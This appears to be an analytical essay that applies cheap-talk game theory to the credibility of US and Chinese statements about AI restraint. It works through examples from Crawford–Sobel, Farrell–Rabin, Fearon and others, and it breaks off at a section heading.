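# Shared interests and the information in costless AI restraint statements between rival states

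## Cheap talk, private information and AI restraint statements

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and makes claims that the listener can't check at the time. Governments do a lot of it, and some of what they now tell each other about artificial intelligence fits the description closely. On November 20, 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. Both sides accepted, in his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. (Bessent's word for the technology was "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI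 in general.)

The Chinese account gives less detail on this point. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. As of November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

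The two sides may have learned nothing from these statements, since neither government was ever likely to announce the opposite. But people believe costless statements every day, often with good reason, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when they should.

### An applicant and an employer

An example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) illustrates most of the vocabulary. Sally is applying to a company called Rayco, which has two open jobs. One demands high ability, while the other suits someone of low ability because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Only Sally knows her ability, so it is her private information. She is the sender, the party that knows something and speaks, and Rayco is the receiver, the party that listens and then acts. Before she speaks, Rayco considers high and low ability equally likely.

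Rayco and Sally have partly shared aims. Rayco cares about how well Sally does the work, and Sally cares about her own comfort and pay. Farrell and Rabin give two versions of the payoffs, which differ in one number.

| Sally's ability | Job Rayco gives her | Version 1: payoff to Sally, to Rayco | Version 2: payoff to Sally, to Rayco |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| High | Undemanding | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
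| Low | Demanding | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Low | Undemanding | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

In version 1 Sally wants whichever job fits her, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. If the two couldn't talk, Rayco would think each job equally likely to fit her. It would offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one, and Sally would average 0.5. When she can speak, Rayco's average rises to 2 and hers to 1.5. Her words don't directly affect either payoff. Both gain only because Rayco acts on what she says, which is Farrell and Rabin's reply to economists who ask why anybody would tell the truth when talk is costless.

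In version 2 the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so a low-ability Sally now gets a payoff of 2 from it. Sally would therefore claim high ability whatever her actual ability. Rayco knows this, so it ignores the claim and offers the undemanding job. This hurts a high-ability Sally. Her claim is true, and Rayco would do better to believe it, but she can't convince Rayco because a low-ability Sally would say the same thing.

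Both results describe an equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own behavior. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the conditions for an equilibrium when one party talks and the other acts. Whatever the sender knows, she picks the message that gets her the best available response. The receiver picks the best action given what it believes after hearing the message. Those beliefs must follow from the sender's actual behavior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

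A message is informative if it changes what a rational receiver believes. As an invented example, suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington means to keep humans in charge of military strikes at 60 percent. If an American government would make the promise whether or not it meant it, Beijing's estimate stays at 60 percent after the promise. If a sincere government would always make the promise but an insincere one would make it only half the time, the estimate rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 percent. The wording of the promise is the same in both cases, but Beijing learns something from it only if an insincere government would sometimes have kept quiet.

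Every game of this kind also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. If Rayco ignores Sally, she may as well send random messages, and if her messages are random, Rayco is right to ignore them. This holds even in version 1, where she has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling outcome absurd there, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The listener can still disbelieve the message, but shouldn't fail to understand it. That seems right for a job interview, but it relies on how people behave, and the mathematics doesn't rule babbling out. Two governments could share many interests and still treat each other's statements as noise.

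### Identical and opposed interests

How much talk can achieve depends on how the two parties' preferences line up. Write θ for the true state of affairs, a_R(θ) for the action the receiver would choose if it knew θ, and u_S for the sender's payoff. Where the receiver has one best action in each state, Wolitzky's condition for an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything is

u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ′), θ) for every true state θ and every other state θ′.

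This condition means that the sender never gains by misreporting the state of the world. It always holds when the sender and receiver have identical interests, because the receiver's best action is also the sender's best action. A lie could only lead the receiver to choose an action the sender likes less.

At the other end are zero-sum games, in which one party's gain is exactly the other's loss. The receiver can always secure the payoff it would get with no communication by ignoring the message, and the sender can always hold the receiver to that payoff by saying the same thing whatever the facts. Every equilibrium therefore gives both parties the same payoffs as babbling, so talk is worthless to them.

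Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, had already drawn this contrast in prose. He wrote that promises and threats "are of no consequence" in the theory of zero-sum games, because any connection they created between the players would hurt one of them, and that player could break it. In the opposite limiting case, the players win or lose together. His examples are chess, in which players benefit from being secretive, and charades, in which they benefit from being understood.

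Schelling used one story to illustrate the range from pure conflict to pure coordination. Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. The game is pure conflict if Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one. It is pure coordination if both win by getting off at the same station. In a third version, both gain by meeting, but each prefers a different station. Schelling thought this mixture of shared and opposed interests was normal in bargaining, including bargaining under the threat of war. The shared interest can be as small as a wish to avoid mutual disaster. The background paper for his 2005 economics award, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, describes this move away from zero-sum games as the core of the book.

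The United States and China belong in the mixed range on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he said American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the proper chip restrictions would be in place. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that costless statements can still convey information in the mixed range, but less precisely. An early application, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987), looked at firms deciding whether to enter a natural-monopoly market. Talking first helped the firms coordinate, but even a little conflict between them kept that coordination incomplete.

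Talk can also fail between parties who are far from pure conflict. In version 2, Sally and Rayco agree completely about what should happen if she is able. Her claim still fails because she wants the same response from Rayco whatever the truth is, which economists call transparent motives. This is probably a more realistic worry about AI statements than zero-sum rivalry. A government is in Sally's position if it wants its rival to relax whether or not its own AI program is under control.

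### What a restraint statement is

Here, a restraint statement is a state's declaration that it will limit, or keep human control over, some development or use of AI. The Shenzhen understanding is one example, and a single government's promise never to let software order a missile launch would be another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" more narrowly, to mean the United States choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI would let it do so easily.

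Such statements draw on several kinds of private information. A government may know how its systems behaved in tests, what its armed forces plan to automate, and how much its leaders fear losing control of the technology. That fear may be the hardest to convey. Schelling asked how Americans could know how much the Soviet leadership would dislike a war that annihilated both sides. He thought secrecy was only part of the problem, because the Soviets might at some point desperately want Americans to know the truth and still have no way to make them believe it.

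A promise of restraint also describes the speaker's own future conduct, which the speaker can still change. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to statements about plans. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. The statement "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker wants company at dinner.

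A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so talking beforehand changes nothing.

The stag hunt is less clear-cut. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to do the same. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. On these payoffs, the listener should hunt stag only if at least seven-eighths sure that the speaker will too. The game theorist Robert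 Aumann concluded that talk would be useless here. Farrell and Rabin found his argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

The credibility of a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons depends heavily on which of these games two rival states are playing. If each side would rather automate no matter what the other does, the promise is no more credible than the slacker's. If each would prefer to hold back provided the other did, the promise is closer to the hunter's, and a listener who is already fairly trusting could reasonably act on it.

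The promise itself is costless in either case. A minister can make it in a television interview, and a government that intends to break it can use the same words as one that intends to keep it. An inspection regime or a treaty penalty would change that, but inspection for AI is still immature. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to confirm both that the systems it knows about lack the worrying capability or tendency and that no others exist in secret. They describe the technology for the first task as nascent. They treat private diplomatic assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk, which gives noisy but not worthless evidence of intentions.

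A pure cheap-talk model leaves out other ways a state can get a rival to believe it. One is a costly signal, which requires a sacrifice in advance that an insincere state would be unwilling to make. Mobilizing troops in a crisis is the usual example for threats. Patell and Guest doubt that costly signals work well for reassurance about powerful AI, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from looking harmless and would send one too. Another way is to make a promise in public, so that voters or other governments will punish the leader who breaks it. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs, and because of them a public restraint statement may not be completely costless. They may be small here, since Patell and Guest are unsure that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A state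 may also want to protect a reputation for honesty built up over earlier promises. Without these mechanisms, a listener's only reason to believe a restraint statement is that the speaker would be worse off if the listener got the facts wrong.

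## The Crawford–Sobel model: why partly shared interests produce coarse messages

Two governments can both lose if one of them misjudges how dangerous AI is, and still disagree about how much caution a given danger calls for. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the better-informed side can tell the other in that situation. In what economists call a partition equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. Crawford and Sobel showed, for a broad class of preferences, that the sender can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Their proof that these equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the result. The best-known version assumes equally likely facts and squared losses, and can be solved with school algebra.

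### The setup

Suppose Washington has tested its most advanced systems and knows how dangerous AI is, while Beijing has run no such tests. Write the danger as a number θ between 0 and 1. Before Washington speaks, Beijing considers every value equally likely. Washington sends a message, and Beijing then chooses a, the amount by which it slows its own AI development, measured on the same scale. The payoffs are

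Beijing: −(a − θ)²

Washington: −(a − θ − b)²

Beijing does best when a equals θ. Washington does best when Beijing slows down a little more, to θ + b, perhaps because an accident in China would also hurt Americans or because Washington wants to keep its lead. The bias, b, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would choose with the same knowledge. Both sides know b. The values below are illustrations, not estimates of the actual bias between the United States and China.

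Both governments want Beijing to slow down more when the danger is greater, and Washington doesn't want an unlimited slowdown. If the danger is 0.20 and b is 0.05, Washington's ideal slowdown is 0.25, so it would rather see Beijing at 0.20 than at 0.40.

### Why full honesty unravels

If b is still 0.05 and the true danger is 0.30, Washington wants a slowdown of 0.35. If Beijing believes every number it hears, an honest report gets a slowdown of only 0.30, so Washington reports 0.35. But if Beijing expects this and subtracts 0.05 from whatever it hears, Washington does better by reporting 0.40. Each correction makes a larger exaggeration worthwhile, and the two sides never reach a point where both would want to stop.

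Wolitzky gives a more general argument, which also rules out cleverer codes. For any two different slowdowns that Washington can get from Beijing by choosing its words, there is a level of danger at which Washington is indifferent between them. Below that level, Washington sends the message that gets the smaller slowdown, and above it, the message that gets the larger one. Beijing knows this, so its smaller slowdown must be at or below the dividing level and its larger one at or above it.

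At the dividing level, Washington's ideal response is b above that level, and Washington is indifferent between the two responses only if its ideal is halfway between them. The smaller response is no higher than the dividing level, so it is at least b below the halfway point, and the two responses are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of responses that far apart fit between 0 and 1, so Washington can't have a separate believable message for every level of danger.

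### How wide the ranges are

Let θ_n be the edge between two neighboring ranges, one from θ_(n−1) to θ_n and the other from θ_n to θ_(n+1). When Beijing learns only which range the danger is in, its best response is the midpoint of that range. When the danger is exactly at θ_n, Washington must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the more alarming one, it would also prefer it when the danger was very slightly lower, so θ_n would not be the edge.

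Washington's ideal at the edge is θ_n + b, so indifference means that this point is equally far from both midpoints:

(θ_n + b) − (θ_(n−1) + θ_n)/2 = (θ_n + θ_(n+1))/2 − (θ_n + b)

Write w_n for the width of the lower range and w_(n+1) for the width of the upper one. The equation becomes

w_n/2 + b = w_(n+1)/2 − b, and so w_(n+1) = w_n + 4b.

Each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With N messages, the widths are w₁, w₁ + 4b, w₁ + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

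N·w₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The narrowest range must have a positive width, so N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. That allows two messages when b is below 1/4, three when it is below 1/12, and four when it is below 1/24.

Once b reaches 1/4, Washington can't convey anything. If b is 1/4 and Washington finds no danger, it wants Beijing to slow down by 0.25. Convincing Beijing that there is no danger would get it 0, and saying nothing useful would get it 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. Both are equally far from what it wants. If b is any larger, even a government that finds no danger would rather claim there is some, so the reassuring message disappears and the alarming one no longer means anything.

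### Two worked cases

With b at 0.05, three messages satisfy the condition (2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6) and four do not (1.2). The narrowest range has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each later range is 0.20 wider than the one before. With b at 0.15, only two messages are possible, and the widths are 0.20 and 0.80.

| | b = 0.05 | b = 0.15 | Nothing said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges of danger | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 0.20, 0.20 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
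| Beijing's responses | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Remaining variance | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.083 |

The remaining variance is the average squared gap between Beijing's response and the true danger. A range of width w leaves a variance of w²/12 and contains the truth with probability w, so the total is the sum of w³/12 over all the ranges. The square root of this total is the typical error in Beijing's response, which is about 0.13 when b is 0.05, 0.21 when b is 0.15, and 0.29 when Beijing hears nothing. Talk removes about four-fifths of the variance when b is 0.05. It still removes a little under half when b is 0.15, even though only two statements are possible and nobody can check them.

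The number of messages rises slowly as interests converge. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* that a bias of 0.04 allows four messages and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. In the seven-message case, the two sides' ideal responses differ by only a hundredth of the scale, but the most alarming message still covers about a quarter of it, from 0.74 to 1.

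Washington gains nothing on average from its wish to exaggerate. Beijing allows for the bias, so its average response is 0.50 in every equilibrium, the same as the average danger. Washington's average loss is b² plus the variance in the danger that remains after Beijing hears the message, or about 0.018 when b is 0.05. If Beijing could trust every number, the loss would be only b², or 0.0025. Before it sees its test results, Washington would therefore choose to give up the ability to exaggerate. Once it has the results, it always prefers to report a slightly higher number, and Beijing knows this.

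### Wide alarms and narrow reassurances

In both cases the alarming messages cover wider ranges than the reassuring ones. When b is 0.05, the most reassuring message covers a band of 0.13, while the most alarming one covers more than half the scale. Washington wants Beijing to worry, so Beijing can take an admission that there is little to worry about almost at face value. Washington would like to send an alarm anyway, so Beijing can believe one only if it covers a wide range of danger levels.

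Messages in the model are therefore least precise when the danger is high, which is when precision would matter most. If the true danger is 0.95, Beijing hears the top message and slows down by only 0.73. It would have chosen 0.95 if it had known the true danger, and Washington would have preferred 1.00. If the true danger is 0.50, the same message makes Beijing slow down by more than either side wants.

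In a Stanford lecture on cheap talk, Kevin Smith compares the ranges to a financial analyst's buy, hold and sell recommendations, and points out that a firm with an upward bias gives more precise information when it is doing badly. In a Columbia lecture, Mark Dean (2017) works through the case where the sender wants a smaller response than the receiver would choose. The pattern then reverses, and reassuring messages cover a wider range of situations than alarming ones. A government that wants its rival to relax is in this position, so its statement that everything is under control could cover many situations.

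The ranges describe what Beijing learns, and the wording can be almost anything. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams. If the danger fell in the top range, Washington could announce an exact figure picked at random from that range, and Beijing would learn only that the danger was somewhere in it. A precise-sounding statement can therefore be coarse, so the model doesn't by itself explain why diplomats choose vague words.

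### Which equilibrium to expect

The figures above assume that the two sides use as many messages as they can. With b at 0.05, there is also a two-message equilibrium, with its edge at 0.40, and a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. The remaining variance is 0.083 with babbling, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. The two governments therefore gain much more by moving from babbling to two messages than by adding a third.

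Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most messages. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) recounts their informal argument that both sides do better in it on average and that it is an obvious one to settle on. With squared losses, both sides rank the equilibria the same way before the sender learns the facts, because each wants the remaining variance to be as small as possible.

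Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this compelling, because the sender already knows the facts when it speaks. Suppose b is 0.05 and the danger is 0.45. Washington then wants a slowdown of 0.50, which is what babbling would give it. The best it can get in the three-message equilibrium is 0.30, so it would rather Beijing ignored everything it said.

The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody was expected to send. When messages are costless, a babbling sender may use every available message at random, so no message is unexpected. Farrell proposed a stricter test, in which the receiver must believe a new statement if the senders it describes, and no others, would want to make it. In the uniform-quadratic case, this test rejects every equilibrium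 whenever there is more than one. The criterion in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) can't single out the most informative equilibrium either.

Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call "no incentive to separate". It requires that the sender with the lowest possible θ, here a Washington that has found no danger, do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if Beijing knew the truth. With b at 0.05, this sender wants a slowdown of 0.05 and would get 0 if Beijing knew, missing its ideal by 0.05. Babbling gives it a slowdown of 0.50 and the two-message equilibrium gives it 0.20, both further from its ideal than 0 is. The three-message equilibrium gives it 0.07, which is closer, so only that equilibrium meets the condition.

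In the uniform-quadratic case, the condition always selects the equilibrium with the most messages. The sender with no danger to report gets the response w₁/2 and prefers it to 0 as long as w₁ is at most 4b. If w₁ is larger than 4b, there is room for another range below it, and an equilibrium with one more message exists.

The condition should hold even though this sender cannot prove what it knows, because Beijing has little reason to doubt a government that wants it to worry but tells it not to. Chen and colleagues also give more formal reasons. They add either a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver believes whatever it hears, or a small penalty for lying, and then let these shrink towards zero. The equilibria that remain satisfy the condition, provided that a sender facing more danger never sends a less alarming message. In the version with a penalty for lying, the receiver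 must also never respond less to a more alarming message. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same selection with a different method. If players must use strategies that are ordered in this way, repeatedly discarding inferior strategies leaves a single equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other also reach it.

This result depends heavily on the ordering. Chen and colleagues note that without it, a version of the model with a limited set of facts, messages and actions and a few honest players can still end up at any of the original equilibria. Diplomats probably share an understanding that "grave danger" means more than "some concern", so the most informative equilibrium seems a reasonable benchmark for two governments that listen to each other. It is less useful as a forecast, because two governments that already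 dismiss each other's warnings can stay in the babbling equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues point out that if a sender could back up an alarm by proving that θ was at least as high as it claimed, every equilibrium with ranges would give way to full disclosure. The sender with the highest θ would prove it, the next highest would then want to distinguish itself from those below it, and so on. Washington might be able to provide something like this proof by sharing its test results, though that would also show Beijing what its systems can do.

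### Software that reveals more than the equilibrium

In equilibrium, each side has correctly worked out what the other is doing. Two experiments with software senders suggest that less careful players can convey more information.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a program that learns which messages serve it best when the receiver always responds optimally to its current habits. When the two had the same interests, the program moved away from babbling and reached a highly informative language. When the program was biased, no outcome was stable, not even the Crawford–Sobel equilibria. In simulations, it sent one message for all values of θ above some threshold. Below the threshold it revealed nearly everything but kept inflating its claims, so the meaning of each message kept shifting. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium. As in the original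 model, alarms were coarser than reassurances.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight large language models the sender's role and told them b and the payoff rule. The models mostly announced θ + b, which reveals θ to anyone who knows b. Messages from the seven models that reliably followed the message format carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. The four reasoning models could often state the correct ranges when told how many there should be, but they never used them unprompted.

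That result isn't good evidence of extra honesty, because coarse messages wouldn't have helped the models in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages and the true values, so it subtracted the exaggeration. Beijing has no record of past American warnings matched with the true level of danger, so it would have to guess how much to subtract, which brings back the spiral of exaggeration and correction.

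### When the receiver has only two options

Beijing may have to choose between carrying on (a = 0) and pausing (a = 1), with nothing in between. With the same squared losses, it wants to pause if it expects the danger to be above 0.50. Washington wants Beijing to pause whenever the danger is above 0.50 − b. Smith shows that Washington can then simply recommend one or the other.

Suppose the bias b is 0.15. Washington recommends a pause whenever the danger is above 0.35. Beijing knows this, so when it hears the recommendation, it expects a danger of 0.675 and pauses. If Washington says that Beijing can carry on, the expected danger is 0.175, and Beijing carries on. Beijing follows Washington's advice for any bias below 1/2, twice the limit for the sliding scale. Washington also has some influence that it lacks in the original model, because Beijing now pauses 65 percent of the time rather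 than 50.

Coarse messages lose little here because Beijing needs to know only which side of the line the danger is on. The two sides disagree only when the danger is between 0.35 and 0.50, where Beijing doesn't lose much by pausing. Measured by squared loss, the recommendation gives Beijing 91 percent of the value of full honesty when b is 0.15 and 99 percent when b is 0.05. The sliding scale gave 48 and 81 percent. In related work on public goods, Kawamura finds that yes-or-no messages are a robust way to communicate when the main problem is exaggeration.

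Some important AI decisions do look like this, such as whether to halt a training run or whether to let software start a military operation. The recommendation can still fail if the receiver has a high threshold for following it. Suppose Beijing would pause only if it expected the danger to be above 0.90, while Washington wanted a pause from 0.75 upwards. A recommendation to pause would then imply an average danger of 0.875, so Beijing would carry on. The same bias of 0.15 that did little harm when the threshold was 0.50 now makes the warning useless.

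Full honesty is also easier to sustain when the facts come in a few distinct levels. In an example from Wolitzky, θ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. When θ is 0, a sender with a bias of 3/16 would claim 0.25, because this overshoots its ideal by only 1/16, while the truth falls short by 3/16. But if the bias is 1/8 or less, full honesty is possible, because claiming the next level up would miss the sender's ideal by at least as much as telling the truth. An official scale of danger levels wouldn't achieve this if the underlying danger still varied smoothly, since a government could round a borderline case up.

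### What catastrophic losses change

Squared losses penalize slowing down too much and too little equally. That is hard to defend for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because slightly too little caution might be fatal, which is far worse than the growth wasted by slightly too much.

Suppose both governments lose three times as much from slowing down by 0.1 too little as from slowing down by 0.1 too much, and losses grow in proportion to the mistake. Beijing, the receiver, then becomes more cautious, and its best response to a range is three-quarters of the way up it. If it hears nothing, the range is 0 to 1, so it slows down by 0.75. As long as both sides weigh the mistakes identically, a smaller bias still allows finer messages, and messages can be as precise as the two sides like when the bias is close to zero.

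Communication is much worse if the two sides weigh mistakes differently. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé 2018) studies a sender and receiver who have no bias in the usual sense, because they agree on the right action for every value of θ, but who differ in how they compare the two kinds of mistake. Suppose Beijing minds both equally, while Washington minds too little slowing twice as much as too much. When Washington reports a range of θ, Beijing responds with the midpoint. At the edge between two ranges, Washington is indifferent only if the response above is twice as far away as the response below, so each range must be twice as wide as the one below it.

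Ranges that double in width are much less informative than ranges that grow by a fixed amount. With four messages, the widths are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. Adding messages only subdivides the low end, and the top range never shrinks below half the scale. In general, if κ is the smaller of the two sides' relative weights divided by the larger, the widest range covers at least 1 − κ of the scale. The widest range is at the top when too little slowing matters relatively more to the sender than to the receiver, as it does here. In the opposite case it is at the bottom, and the reassurances are the coarse messages.

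Full honesty is also an equilibrium in this setup, since the two sides agree on the right response to every known θ. But Dilmé shows that only the coarse equilibria remain if the sender observes θ with even a tiny error or bias. A small error matters because Washington, unsure of the exact danger, wants to add a safety margin that Beijing would leave out. No test measures an AI system's danger exactly, so two governments could agree on the right response to every level of danger and still be unable to exchange precise warnings.

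This depends on the losses having a sharp corner at the right action, so that even tiny mistakes do more harm in one direction than in the other. If the losses curve smoothly around the right action, small mistakes in either direction do about the same harm, and Dilmé notes that a small bias then permits precise talk again, even when large mistakes are very lopsided. For AI, which case applies depends on whether slightly too little caution makes an accident slightly more likely or crosses a line beyond which nobody can recover control.

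## Warnings about danger and promises of restraint in models of interstate talk

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen covered both AI safety risks and human control of AI. Talk of risks is a warning about how dangerous the technology is, while talk of human control is closer to a promise about what a government will do. Restraint statements often mix the two, but a rival has different reasons for believing each.

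Warnings fit the Crawford–Sobel model fairly well, because the slowdown that Washington wants from Beijing depends on how great the danger is. Promises usually don't fit. Suppose Beijing is trying to judge whether Washington really will keep humans in charge of military strikes. Washington would like Beijing to hold back in return whether it means the promise or secretly plans to automate, and perhaps even more if it plans to automate, so it makes the promise in both cases.

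If Washington cares mostly about its lead, it might welcome any Chinese slowdown, however small the danger, and its warnings would then be as empty as its promises. For the biased-advice model to apply, Washington must sometimes think that China is being too cautious. That could happen if an exaggerated alarm led American voters to demand that their own labs stop, or frightened Beijing into drastic action. Fear of an accident in China isn't enough by itself, because it gives Washington another reason to want China to slow down.

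A warning can also make a promise more believable. A government that thinks its own systems might escape control has a selfish reason to supervise them closely, so a rival that believes the warning should find a promise of supervision more plausible. This effect is strongest for promises the government would want to keep anyway, and much weaker for a promise to stop building more capable systems, because keeping it might mean falling behind.

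### Senders that always want the same response

Sally had transparent motives when she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, worked out how much such a sender can communicate. Every message the sender uses must give it the same expected payoff, because if one message did better than another, the sender would always choose the better one, whatever the facts were.

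This doesn't rule out all communication. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad. The think tank knows which is good, but the lawmaker considers both equally likely to be and will pass a reform only if at least three-quarters sure it is good. The think tank gets 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does, regardless of which is good.

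If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But it can communicate by recommending reform 2 too often.

| Recommendation | How often the think tank sends it when reform 1 is good | How often when reform 2 is good | Lawmaker's confidence in the recommended reform | Lawmaker's response | Think tank's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass reform 1 | 2/3 | Never | Certain | Passes it | 1 |
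| Pass reform 2 | 1/3 | Always | 3/4 | Passes it half the time | 1 |

After hearing a recommendation for reform 2, the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing, so passing it half the time is a reasonable response. The think tank gets 1 on average from either recommendation, so it has no reason to prefer one. Without communication, the lawmaker would do nothing and the think tank would get 0. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by "degrading self-serving information", meaning that the recommendation the think tank would most like the lawmaker to follow has to be the less reliable one.

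The arrangement is fragile because the think tank gains nothing by looking at the facts. Two-thirds of its recommendations are for reform 2, and it would do just as well making them at random in the same proportion. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) makes the general point that nothing the receiver does can make such a sender strictly prefer an informative strategy.

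A promise of restraint on a single issue is even less able to convey information. The think tank could communicate because evidence against one reform was evidence for the other, and it preferred either reform to none. But Washington always wants Beijing to hold back, and the more Beijing trusts Washington, the more it does so. Two messages can therefore bring the same response only if they leave Beijing equally trusting, or if the difference in trust is too small to affect what Beijing does.

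The earlier example, in which an American promise raised Beijing's estimate of American sincerity from 60 to 75 percent, assumed that an insincere government would sometimes keep quiet. But if the promise made Beijing more restrained, an insincere government would have no reason to keep quiet. It would make the promise every time, and Beijing's estimate would stay at 60 percent.

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) reach the same result for the security dilemma, in which states that would prefer peace arm or attack because they fear each other. Some groups in their model always choose conflict, while others prefer peace if they feel safe enough. All of them want the other side to cooperate, so free reassurances convey no information. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that even a tiny cost of sending a reassuring message could restore some information, provided that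 the cost was lowest for the senders with the most reassuring news. But in their formula, the chance that the receiver cooperates rises in proportion to the cost, so a tiny cost raises that chance only slightly.

### Why states exaggerate in a crisis

The same difficulty arises with threats. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. In his model, state A can seize part of what is in dispute, and state B then gives in or fights. A doesn't know how much B would mind the costs of a war. Seizing more gains A more if B gives in, but makes war more likely. Unless its own costs of fighting are large, A does best to accept some risk of war.

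Fearon adds a costless announcement to the model, so that B can tell A what it would fight for. He finds that A makes the same demand whatever B says, as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random. If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make that announcement whether or not it was willing to fight.

His main example is the crisis of July 1914. On July 21, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was a fair account of what Russia would do, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

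Both states in Fearon's model want to avoid war, which is about as large an interest as two states can share. B's announcement is still uninformative, because B wants A to take as little as possible whether or not B would fight. Promises of AI restraint have the same problem, except that a government with something to hide exaggerates its willingness to hold back, while B exaggerates its willingness to fight. Two governments could therefore both dread an AI catastrophe and still have no reason to believe each other's promises.

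Fearon thinks that talk can sometimes work. He allows for reputations and costly signals, and notes that costless talk matters in some other bargaining models.

Sometimes a state wants its rival to know the truth but can't prove it without weakening its own position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Russians might have compromised if they had known how strong the Japanese army was. But they had no reason to believe an unsupported claim about its strength, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win. A government with alarming AI test results may face the same choice between making a claim that its rival won't believe and offering proof that reveals too much.

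Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't commit themselves to keeping an agreement. This is more troubling for promises, because it applies even if neither side has any secrets. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Each knows what the other wants, but neither can bind himself not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops AI that far surpasses people. It concludes that both add to the risk of a pre-emptive war, and that the inability to commit matters more. In that case, even if Washington convinced Beijing that it sincerely intends to hold back today, Beijing would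 still have to worry about what Washington would do once it was far ahead.

### Threats that provoke a reaction

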